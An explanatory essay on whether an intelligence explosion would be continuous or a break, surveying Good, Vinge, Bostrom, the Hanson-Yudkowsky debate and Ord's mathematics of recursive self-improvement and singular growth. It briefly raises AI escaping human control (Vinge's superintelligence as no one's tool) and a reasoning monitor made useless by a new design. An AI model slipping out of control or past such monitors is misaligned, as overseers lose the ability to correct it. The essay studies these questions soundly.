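# Continuous and discontinuous models of an intelligence explosion, and what a break would make obsolete

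## What do people mean by a continuous or a discontinuous intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems helping to build more capable ones. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea around 1960. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that does intellectual work well enough can design a better machine, which can then design an even better one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It doesn't have to lead to an explosion. It may only speed research up by a fixed factor, or it may stall because each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

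People who expect an intelligence explosion disagree about whether it would be continuous. Some think it would continue the growth of recent years, perhaps many times faster, with each system recognisably developed from the last. Others expect a break, after which something else would replace today's systems and make obsolete the products, tests, safeguards and laws that people have built around them. Writers use the word "discontinuity" to mean several different things, which makes the disagreement hard to state.

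### How present systems improve

The best-known AI systems of the 2020s are large language models. A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted through training, without anyone writing down the rules by which the finished model works. Developers run enormous amounts of text through the program, and at each point it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. A training procedure then shifts all the numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually follows more probable. After many such adjustments, the program can continue almost any text plausibly, which takes a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge and something like reasoning. Further training turns it into an assistant. The model produces answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and the procedure shifts the numbers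 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be math problems with known answers, or faulty software that counts as repaired once it passes a hidden test. A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so models from different years can go on the same chart. Claims that AI progress has jumped or sped up are usually about charts like this.

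Much of the case for expecting smooth progress comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's error in predicting text to the computing power that went into its training. A common form is

L = E + A / C^a

where L is the average error, C is the amount of computation, and E is a floor that no amount of computation removes. Researchers fit the constants A and a to measurements, on the assumption that the size of the model and the amount of data grow along with C. Suppose that a is 0.05. Ten times the computation then divides the removable part of the error by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, so it falls by about 11 percent, and another tenfold increase takes off 11 percent of what is left. These gains are expensive but predictable. Developers can fit the formula on small, cheap models and forecast the error of a large one before they pay for it. That regularity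 is the main attraction of continued scaling, meaning more computing power, more data and better training for the same broad kind of system.

The scaling-law formula predicts a model's error on text, which is not the same as what the model can do. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), allows that growth in scale could reach tipping points where new abilities appear. The formula also describes only one family of systems, and a new design could follow a different curve. It has no term for AI systems that take over the research.

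### Where the idea of a break comes from

Good used the word "explosion" in a 1959 lecture for IBM, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces. He expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines once machines began designing better machines. The most quoted version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since machine design is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and in the excerpts at organism.earth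 he adds that it would transform society in "an unimaginable way".

The forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on it or on any particular speed. It would hold whether machines needed ten years or an hour to design a successor. Good also predicted, in a point most readers pass over, that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of what developers now build. He declined to say anything about later machines because other machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

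Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that ignorance central to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he borrowed the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". By models he meant people's ideas of how the world works and where it is heading. He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. He also rejected Good's picture of a docile helper,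 arguing that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not quite closed. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would follow. If he was wrong, he said, hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work that sustains it, and no runaway would start.

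Vinge's essay distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence, and the difference bears directly on whether an explosion would continue the present or break with it. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a higher clock speed. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and he complained that most speculation assumed the weak sort. In 1998, Finney, Hanson, Vinge and others followed this up on a mailing list by discussing whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

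Vinge gave no timetable for the transition itself. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made its duration the main question in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the transition a takeoff. It begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, and it ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. In between, there may be a "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement, rather than the work of outsiders. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

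Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration because it determines what people can still do. In a slow takeoff, they can train experts, negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. In a moderate one, they can apply existing political systems and security protocols but have no time to develop new ones. In a fast one, the outcome depends on preparations already in place. Bostrom says most earlier preparations become obsolete in the slow case, even though people usually associate obsolescence with breaks. This is because better solutions gradually come into view during a slow takeoff, while a fast one leaves no time to replace old preparations, even if they don't work.

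Bostrom judged a slow takeoff improbable, while conceding that history offers no precedent for anything faster. He expected the effort going into AI to rise steeply around human level, but not the difficulty of further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on the book, places the weak step in this argument just before crossover, where Bostrom needs either growth to be explosive already or crossover to be near. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A product can therefore be very useful to its developers and still be far from driving its own development.

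### Three claims under one word

Together, Good, Vinge and Bostrom describe at least three ideas that people now call discontinuity. Simple hypothetical cases show that each can be true while the others are false.

Singular growth is growth that, in the mathematical model, passes every finite level before a fixed date. Suppose each system helps build a successor that is twice as capable, and each successor takes half as long to build as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six, then three, and the whole infinite series adds up to twenty-four months. Yet anyone who noticed the halving could predict every point on the curve, and every system on it could be a better-trained language model. Real growth would run into some physical limit before the date, so *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) defines an intelligence explosion as progress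 that approaches the vertical over a large range and presumably levels off later.

A jump is a rise in measured capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose a capability index has climbed 10 points a year for several years and the best model stands at 100, so next year's model should reach 110. A developer then spends far more on computing than anyone had expected, trains the same kind of model, and reaches 130, which is two years' progress above the trend at the old rate. Afterwards the index climbs 10 points a year again. In this example, growth never became singular, and software written for the old model runs on the new one.

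Bostrom describes a larger jump that also needs no self-improvement. In his scenario, programmers go a long time without finding one key insight, and when they find it, their system leaps from below human level to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the idea that a single insight would suffice "grossly implausible" and inconsistent with the field's slow, steady progress. This objection makes the leap seem less likely but doesn't affect the distinction between continuous and discontinuous explosions.

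A change of kind happens when one sort of system replaces another and is so different that what people developed for the old sort doesn't work on the new one. Suppose the same index stands at 100, and a developer abandons language models for a design whose reasoning nobody can read as text. The new system scores 110, exactly on trend, but a safety monitor that scans a language model's written reasoning for signs of trouble now has nothing to scan. Changes of this sort have happened before. Martin and Eth provisionally count three major paradigms in the history of AI: knowledge engineering, in which people wrote the rules by hand, then deep search, then deep learning, which includes language models.

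The three are logically independent, but they can still be connected in practice. A new design could cause a jump, and AI systems that do research could find that design. Vinge's essay includes all three, with a runaway, surprised researchers, and minds that differ from ours by more than speed, which may be why later writers so often treat them as a package. But evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. For instance, a steep curve is not enough to establish whether the systems at the top will resemble those at the bottom.

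Acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress with no sudden change of level. For example, an index has accelerated if it used to rise 10 points a year and now steadily rises 15. Some people would call the kink in the line a discontinuity, and on a chart the kink can be hard to distinguish from the early part of a singular curve.

### Fast progress can be continuous

For years, people in the debate said "fast" and "slow" when they needed "discontinuous" and "continuous", and they didn't even agree on what speeds the words meant. Bostrom would call a three-month takeoff moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would call it fast, because they count months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. CeSIA would call it slow, because it describes a slow takeoff as one that takes months or years. These comparisons are slightly inexact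 because the authors also differ a little on when a takeoff starts and ends.

CeSIA describes continuity, by contrast, as a measure of "surprise". Progress is continuous if people could have extrapolated it from the earlier pattern, however steep that pattern was. If capability has doubled every month since measurement began and doubles again this month, its progress is continuous, though frighteningly fast. Progress can also be slow but discontinuous, as when a field advances slowly for decades, gains ten years' worth of progress in one unexpected step, and then slows again. CeSIA and Martin and Eth both illustrate these combinations as well as slow, continuous progress and fast, discontinuous progress.

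A definition based on surprise depends on what the forecaster expected. In the doubling example above, a forecaster who assumed a constant doubling time of twelve months would have seen a huge jump in the second year, while one who had noticed that the doubling time was halving would have seen none. A claim that progress "broke the trend" means little unless its author specifies the trend and the years used to fit it.

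In one place, CeSIA itself does not fully separate the speed of a takeoff from the shape of its growth curve. It ties slow takeoff to linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff to super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. But the shape of a curve does not determine its speed. For example, an exponential that doubles every week is much faster than a super-exponential that will take another century to become steep.

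Continuity and slowness also help in different ways. If progress is continuous, engineers can test a safety measure on a weaker system and have some reason to think it will work on the next one. If progress is slow, they have time to repair the measure when it fails. When progress is continuous but fast, they get a warning and have little time to act on it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore concludes that some remedies open to governments, including reforming slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if the work begins before the explosion does.

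### The break model and the continuity model

The break model combines Good's loop with his doubt about the principles of later machines. Today's systems have their current form because human engineers, with human habits of thought and the hardware available to them, found that form first. Once machines do the designing, that history would matter little. Their successors would not be based on the interfaces, file formats and training recipes of the 2020s, so improving a present-day product would be irrelevant. A blog post on elmerdata.ai, *The Singularity as a Systems Problem, Not a Problem of Scale* (2026), plainly describes a singularity as "a discontinuity that renders them obsolete", where "them" means current tools. Something fundamentally different would replace ChatGPT rather than develop from it, and people would be unable to understand how the new system reaches its outputs.

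The post illustrates the claim but offers no evidence for it. The claim is about what would follow if a singularity happened, and the rest of the post argues that one may well not happen. The only authority the post cites is Bostrom, whose takeoffs are indeed radical transitions. But his three classes of takeoff differ in duration, and his remark about obsolete preparations applies to the slowest class. The post also says that ChatGPT helped draft it.

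The continuity model starts from how AI systems have improved so far. Developers bought more computing power, gathered more data, hired people to label it, found better training methods and deployed the results through companies and public institutions, all of which takes time. On this view, AI research done by AI is one more input to the same process, though possibly a very large one. A slightly weaker AI researcher will exist before the one that transforms the field and will already have sped up progress, while the pace of experiments, chip supply and customer adoption will still limit parts of the work. In its own argument, the elmerdata post cites electricity, aviation and the internet, which developed through infrastructure, regulation and repeated trial. CeSIA notes that discontinuities in technology have historically been rare, with nuclear weapons as the standard exception.

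People who hold the continuity model can still disagree widely about speed. According to the elmerdata post, intelligence accumulates and does not explode. Others think it does both, along a predictable curve.

The same post lists three developments that would change its assessment: systems that redesign their own architecture without human intervention, abilities that transfer across domains without retraining, and generations that each measurably cut the time and resources needed for the next. These are sensible tests for recursive self-improvement, but they would not show whether an intelligence explosion is continuous or discontinuous, because a system could pass all of them and still be a language model that runs existing software.

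### Who expects what

The best-known debate on these questions is between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later became the main advocate of a takeoff that is explosive and continuous. Martin and Eth summarised the three men's public positions as of 2021 and added a generic sceptic. In the table, "human level" means what they call high-level machine intelligence.

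| | Near-vertical growth through AI improving AI | Jump around human level without self-improvement | Economic growth afterwards | Capability spread over many comparable systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubling every few weeks to months | Yes |
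| Sceptic | No | No | Doubling over years or longer | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, but they disagree about whether the world will first see a year or so of visibly abnormal growth. Hanson's view is the hardest to classify. He expects no runaway and no jump, only a switch to a new steady growth rate, but at that rate the economy would double within months, faster than ever before. The world economy now takes roughly two decades to double.

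Sceptics are a more varied group than the last row suggests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026) in response to technology executives who had announced its arrival. He considered several definitions of the singularity, including growth beyond human control, the merging of people with machines, a horizon past which nobody can see, and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and concluded that none had been met. He does not rule out superintelligence, though he thinks it unlikely this decade. He doubts that there will be "a single magic moment", because intelligence has many dimensions and progress has been faster on some than on others. A person could accept that and still expect very rapid change overall.

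The table doesn't cover changes in the kind of AI system. Martin and Eth asked how fast capability would grow, whether it would jump and how widely it would spread, but not whether the systems at the end would be the same kind as those at the start. CeSIA comes closer with what it calls homogeneity, but that describes how much advanced systems resemble one another during the takeoff, not how much they resemble their predecessors. Yudkowsky and Hanson could agree on everything in the table and still disagree about whether ChatGPT's successors will be language models.

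## Can self-improvement make the growth curve go vertical?

Singular growth, the most literal reading of "explosion", passes every finite level before a fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked out what would have to be true for AI systems to produce it by building better AI systems. He concluded that singular growth is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, mainly because those models leave out generation time, the time from one system to the improved one it helps build. Once a model includes generation time, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it usually doesn't go vertical.

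### The standard equation

Most models of self-improvement start from an equation that links an AI system's capability, A, to the speed at which capability is rising:

dA/dt = k A^r

The left side is the rate of change of A over time, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly current capability affects the pace of progress. If r is negative, progress slows down as capability rises. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the pace, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1/2, doubling A makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and A eventually rises with the square of time. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the pace, and A grows exponentially, by a constant percentage per year, like compound interest.

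When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate itself keeps climbing. Take r = 2, k = 1, and A = 1 at the start. The solution is

A = 1 / (1 − t)

which is easy to check, because the slope of this curve at any moment is 1/(1 − t)², or A². At t = 0.5, A is 2. It is 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and at t = 1 the formula divides by zero. An exponential with the same starting point and the same initial speed would have reached only 2.7 by then.

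Every r above 1 gives a curve with a vertical end, and only the date changes. If A is growing at a rate g at the start, the date is

t* = 1 / ((r − 1) g)

If growth starts at 100 percent a year, the curve goes vertical after one year when r is 2, after ten years when r is 1.1, and after a century when r is 1.01. So growth with r slightly above 1 looks like ordinary exponential growth for a long time.

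In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve like this to one to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that it would go vertical on Friday, 13 November 2026. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, that date is about a month away, and the world population is still finite. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that population growth rates over the last million years were roughly proportional to population size, which amounts to r = 2. The equation can therefore fit a long stretch of history well and still give a wrong prediction of what follows.

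Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The claim is that a hyperbola (the curve in the example above) might fit better than an exponential for a while, before growth stops following it. Capability could rise enormously even if that period is short, because so much of the rise happens near the end.

### Where an exponent above 1 comes from

Several recent models borrow from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is

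dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work or lose time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones, or "fishing out" in economists' terms.

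If the number of researchers stays constant, progress in this equation is slower than exponential, because the exponent on A is 1 − β and β is positive. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

The situation changes when AI systems do the research, because better AI then also means more researchers. Let A now stand for how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then

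L = C A

since software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra research labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and the curve goes vertical. If β is 1 instead, each doubling reduces the growth rate by about 13 percent, and the feedback fades.

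The letter r has two meanings in this literature. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from limited data. This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when Ord's exponent does, but the two numbers usually differ.

Ord points out that this is strictly a model of an "efficiency explosion". The software needs less compute to run, so there is more AI labour, but the equation has no term for improvements in how well the AI thinks. In Vinge's terms, it covers weakly superhuman minds but not strongly superhuman ones. Ord treats the model as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence whenever that was more productive. But he also says that the model does not describe an actual intelligence explosion.

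### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

Raising A to a power is only one way to describe feedback. More generally, the speed of progress could be any function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). To see when such a curve goes vertical, think of it as a climb. Rising by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

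If this integral is finite, its value is the time at which the curve goes vertical; otherwise, the curve never does. The speed f(A) must also stay positive as A increases, or growth stops. For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1, which matches the earlier example. For f(A) = A, the integral grows like log A, which has no limit, so an exponential never goes vertical.

If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A is still finite at every time. The time it takes to reach a given level is the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log log A, and this grows extremely slowly but without limit. Starting at about 2.7, A would be 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2 and about 500 million at t = 3.

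The table gives some of the cases that Ord works out.

| Speed of progress, f(A) | How A grows | Vertical at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | With the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A log A log log A | As a triple exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola, with the rise less concentrated at the end | Yes |
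| A² | As a hyperbola | Yes |
| e^A | Slower than any hyperbola until the last moment | Yes |

Progress could plausibly be proportional to A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn from one another, so that each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason. He thought a literal mathematical singularity unlikely because a finite world could hardly contain infinite knowledge. Still, Ord concedes that the range of functions between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that a little fishing out or stepping on toes would push progress out of it. If progress were continuous, he would consider the whole range a minor point.

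Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) independently derived the same integral test in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They also showed that if progress is always at least as fast as some multiple of A^r, with r above 1, the formula for t* gives the latest possible date for the vertical point. The exact shape of the feedback therefore matters less than whether it stays above the threshold.

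### Improvement comes in steps

All these equations assume that an improvement feeds back into research immediately. An AI system might help design better chips, make its successor's training more efficient, adjust its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but each of these takes time. Ord compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are so short that people hear a smooth rise, and a continuous equation works well enough. A turn of the AI research loop, by contrast, can take months or years.

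Suppose that every generation takes the same time, and that each one adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, the sequence is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, ...

The same feedback in continuous form went vertical at t = 1. If each generation takes one unit of time, the stepped version has only reached 2 by then. It rises extremely fast afterwards but never goes vertical, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A more explosive function doesn't change this. If each generation added e^A, capability would grow like a tower of exponentials, one level higher every generation, and would still be finite on every date.

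Shorter generations bring the staircase closer to the smooth curve. If each generation takes a tenth as long and adds a tenth as much, capability is about 6 at t = 1 and passes 26 million at t = 1.6. The curve still isn't vertical, but that would matter little to anyone living through it. The mathematics rules out an infinite number of generations, but it allows a finite number large enough to be alarming.

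Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time capability takes to double, but doubling time can fall while generation time stays constant. If each generation in the sequence above took a year, the doubling time would fall from 12 months in the first year to about 8, then 4, then 2, because each generation would make a bigger improvement than the one before. Someone who plotted only the doubling times would see them heading for zero and might predict a singularity, even though each generation still took a year.

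### What a vertical curve requires

The generation time can also change from one step to the next. Ord's central theorem is that a process made of discrete steps goes vertical if and only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and capability must rise past every limit as the number of generations grows. He calls the first the Zeno condition because it requires infinitely many steps in a finite time.

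Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to 1. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but they don't meet the condition because their total grows without limit. It grows slowly, taking more than 12,000 generations to pass 10.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In the first, the nth generation takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, yet growth never goes vertical. In the second, growth does go vertical, even though the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, because it takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01.

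Suppose both processes start at A = 1, with time measured in years. Shortly after the end of year two, when both have completed four generations, capability is a number with 620 digits in the first process and about 3 in the second. Yet only the second curve goes vertical, and only after a century. So proving whether growth will be singular does not show whether it will be fast in any period people care about.

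Fixed delays also prevent vertical growth in other kinds of model. Li and colleagues kept the continuous equation but assumed that an improvement in AI takes a fixed time to reach the research workforce, because someone first has to train and deploy the improved system. They proved that in this model any fixed delay, however short, prevents the curve from going vertical. Over each period as long as the delay, the size of the workforce depends only on capability that existed when the period began, so progress during the period is finite. Growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and a ratio λ/β of 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. At that rate, a system that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold about six months later, and a hundred-millionfold about six months after that.

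That proof applies only if the delay affects all the AI labour. Li and colleagues say it doesn't cover systems that also have instantaneous feedback. This is probably the weakest point in the general argument, because an AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. Ord answers that such loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. A system that keeps redesigning its surrounding software without changing the model inside would soon run out of useful changes. That seems right for current systems, but it's an engineering judgment and doesn't follow from the theorem.

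### Solomonoff's four years

The classic example of a shrinking generation time comes from Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the mathematical theory of machine learning. In 1985 he imagined that AI systems could do all the research needed to keep computers getting faster. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. Once the researchers themselves run on computers, each doubling also makes them work twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on. The sum

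2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

means that speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. This works even in discrete steps, since the generation times meet the Zeno condition.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that the speed-ups needn't be so regular. The curve still goes vertical if the hundredth generation is 10,000 times as fast as the first and the thousandth is a million times as fast, but not if they are only 100 and 1,000 times as fast. The threshold is slightly above this second case.

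Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory has to produce the new chips. The first four doublings still happen on schedule, taking 3.75 years in total, and every later one takes three months.

| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
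| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | | 512 |
| 6 years | | 8,192 |

The two curves are identical until year 3.75. Three months later, the curve without the floor reaches infinity, while the curve with the floor grows exponentially, multiplying speed by 16 every year. After six years, speed on the curve with the floor is 8,192, about a thousand times the 8 that the old rate of one doubling every two years would have given.

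Solomonoff's example also relies on other favourable assumptions. Ord notes that keeping computers on their historical trend has taken more and more researchers and capital, and that chips face physical limits. A version of the example based on software avoids some of these problems. Eth and Davidson, two researchers who modelled AI research in 2025, considered systems that speed up the training of their successors. This too could shorten generations for a while, but Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers may avoid part of that wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though nobody knows how far this can go.

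### How an explosion might run out

If generation time has a floor, an explosion should pass through recognisable phases. Ord describes a sequence that he finds plausible, in which each generation improves capability by a constant percentage:

- Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at something like the familiar rate.
- AI does more and more of the research, generation time falls, and the percentage growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
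- AI does all the research and generation time reaches its floor. Capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than at first.
- Capability approaches some upper limit, and the curve levels off.

On this account, the super-exponential phase is a transition between two exponentials. A hyperbola might fit this phase very well, as it fits the first rows of the table above, but then fail once generations can't get any shorter. If each generation added a constant amount rather than a constant percentage, growth in the fast phase would be linear.

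The standard equation for this levelling-off is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. When A is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The same kind of correction can slow super-exponential growth.

Ord lists several things that could set the upper limit. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, can lose a game that starts from a bad enough position, and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead. The most intelligence anyone can get from the energy and matter of one solar system is a lower limit, and the best possible silicon chip or neural network would set a lower one still. Training data may lack whatever people have never written down. Progress may also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Nothing in the growth equations supports the common assumption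 that an intelligence explosion would produce something like a perfectly rational mind, and different explosions could stop at different levels.

Jafari and colleagues consider engineering limits. Facilities have a maximum power supply, cooling capacity and data transfer rate, and physics sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Where such constraints cap the speed of improvement, A can't go vertical. But the cap could be very high, and AI systems could help build more facilities.

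An explosion that only refined neural networks would stop at the best one that physics and the available data allow. Going further would require replacing neural networks with a different kind of AI, which might also improve until it reached a plateau. The equations can't predict such a change, because A is a single number whatever kind of system it describes.

### Which measure goes to infinity

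So far A has meant "capability", but there is no agreed way to measure capability. People who agree on which of two AI systems is more capable can still disagree about what numbers to assign them, and the shape of the curve depends on those numbers.

The same progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another, as chess ratings show. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of Elo points a year, so their progress on the Elo scale is roughly linear. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of beating an opponent. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, so its progress on that measure is exponential.

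Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of measure than whether it is super-exponential. If A goes to infinity on a certain date, log A goes to infinity on the same date. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. A curve that goes vertical on one measure also goes vertical on any similar measure. But growth can be super-exponential on one measure and not on a similar one. For instance, if A grows as a double exponential, log A grows only exponentially.

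Measures that aren't similar can produce completely different growth curves. Suppose an AI system makes an error on 10 percent of its tasks, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. At first it averages about ten tasks between failures. The average rises to about 20 after five months, 100 after nine months, and 1,000 after nine months and 27 days. After ten months it becomes infinite, having followed exactly the hyperbola that r = 2 produces. Over the same period, reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent, with no sudden change as it reaches 100.

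Ord suggests that some singularities in AI progress would be removable, like one of the two infinities in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. That infinity is at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and that a different choice of coordinates removes it. The other infinity, at the centre, remains in any coordinates.

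He is thinking particularly of the time horizon, a popular measure published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It gives the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability of success. A model with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of computer work in METR's test with perfect reliability for any length of time. Other systems might still do harder work of the same kind with far less computation, and the model might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. A longer time horizon also doesn't automatically shorten the time the next generation takes, since it measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

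The efficiency measure in the economic models has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding. With unlimited computing power, AI might solve nearly all such problems and still be mediocre at tasks with no clear test of quality. So even a complete efficiency explosion might not produce a system that outperforms people at everything.

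### What the early part of a curve can show

To learn early whether a rising curve will go vertical, Jafari and colleagues propose that companies monitor a simple slope, the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1 percent. In the standard equation that slope is r, so a value above 1 would be a warning.

The slope depends on the scale used for A. If A grows exponentially, the slope is 1, but the logarithm of A then grows linearly, which gives a slope of 0. Jafari and colleagues claim that rescaling the individual benchmark results wouldn't affect their slope. This can't be true in general, because taking the logarithm of a capability measure is a rescaling.

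The integral test covers the whole climb to infinity, but any record covers only part of it. If progress were proportional to A² until A reached 1,000 and to A from then on, the data up to 1,000 would match a hyperbola perfectly, yet the curve would never go vertical. If progress were instead proportional to A up to 1,000 and to A² afterwards, the record would show a plain exponential until shortly before the explosion. Ord concludes that growth over a finite period can neither confirm nor exclude singular growth unless one already knows the form of the function. A slope above 1 is still weak evidence for singular growth, and a slope below 1 is weak evidence against it.

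Accelerating growth isn't enough to make the curve go vertical. Suppose an AI measure, A, grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate continued to rise by ten points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This outgrows every exponential but never goes vertical, though many people would extrapolate a hyperbola from the first three months.

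Li and colleagues calculated how much data an observer would need, under very favourable conditions, to tell steady exponential growth from singular growth. In their model, discoveries arrive at random times, and each one multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait between discoveries stays the same under exponential growth, but shrinks by a constant factor after each discovery under singular growth. The observer knows the initial pace and how quickly the waits would shrink, and only has to decide which kind of growth is happening, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way.

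If each discovery improves capability by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them to detect the acceleration, which takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the curve goes vertical. If each discovery doubles capability, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months. These figures assume that capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and Li and colleagues present them as illustrations, not forecasts. If the observer didn't know how quickly the waits would shrink, the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, and no fixed number of discoveries would be enough to detect it reliably in every case.

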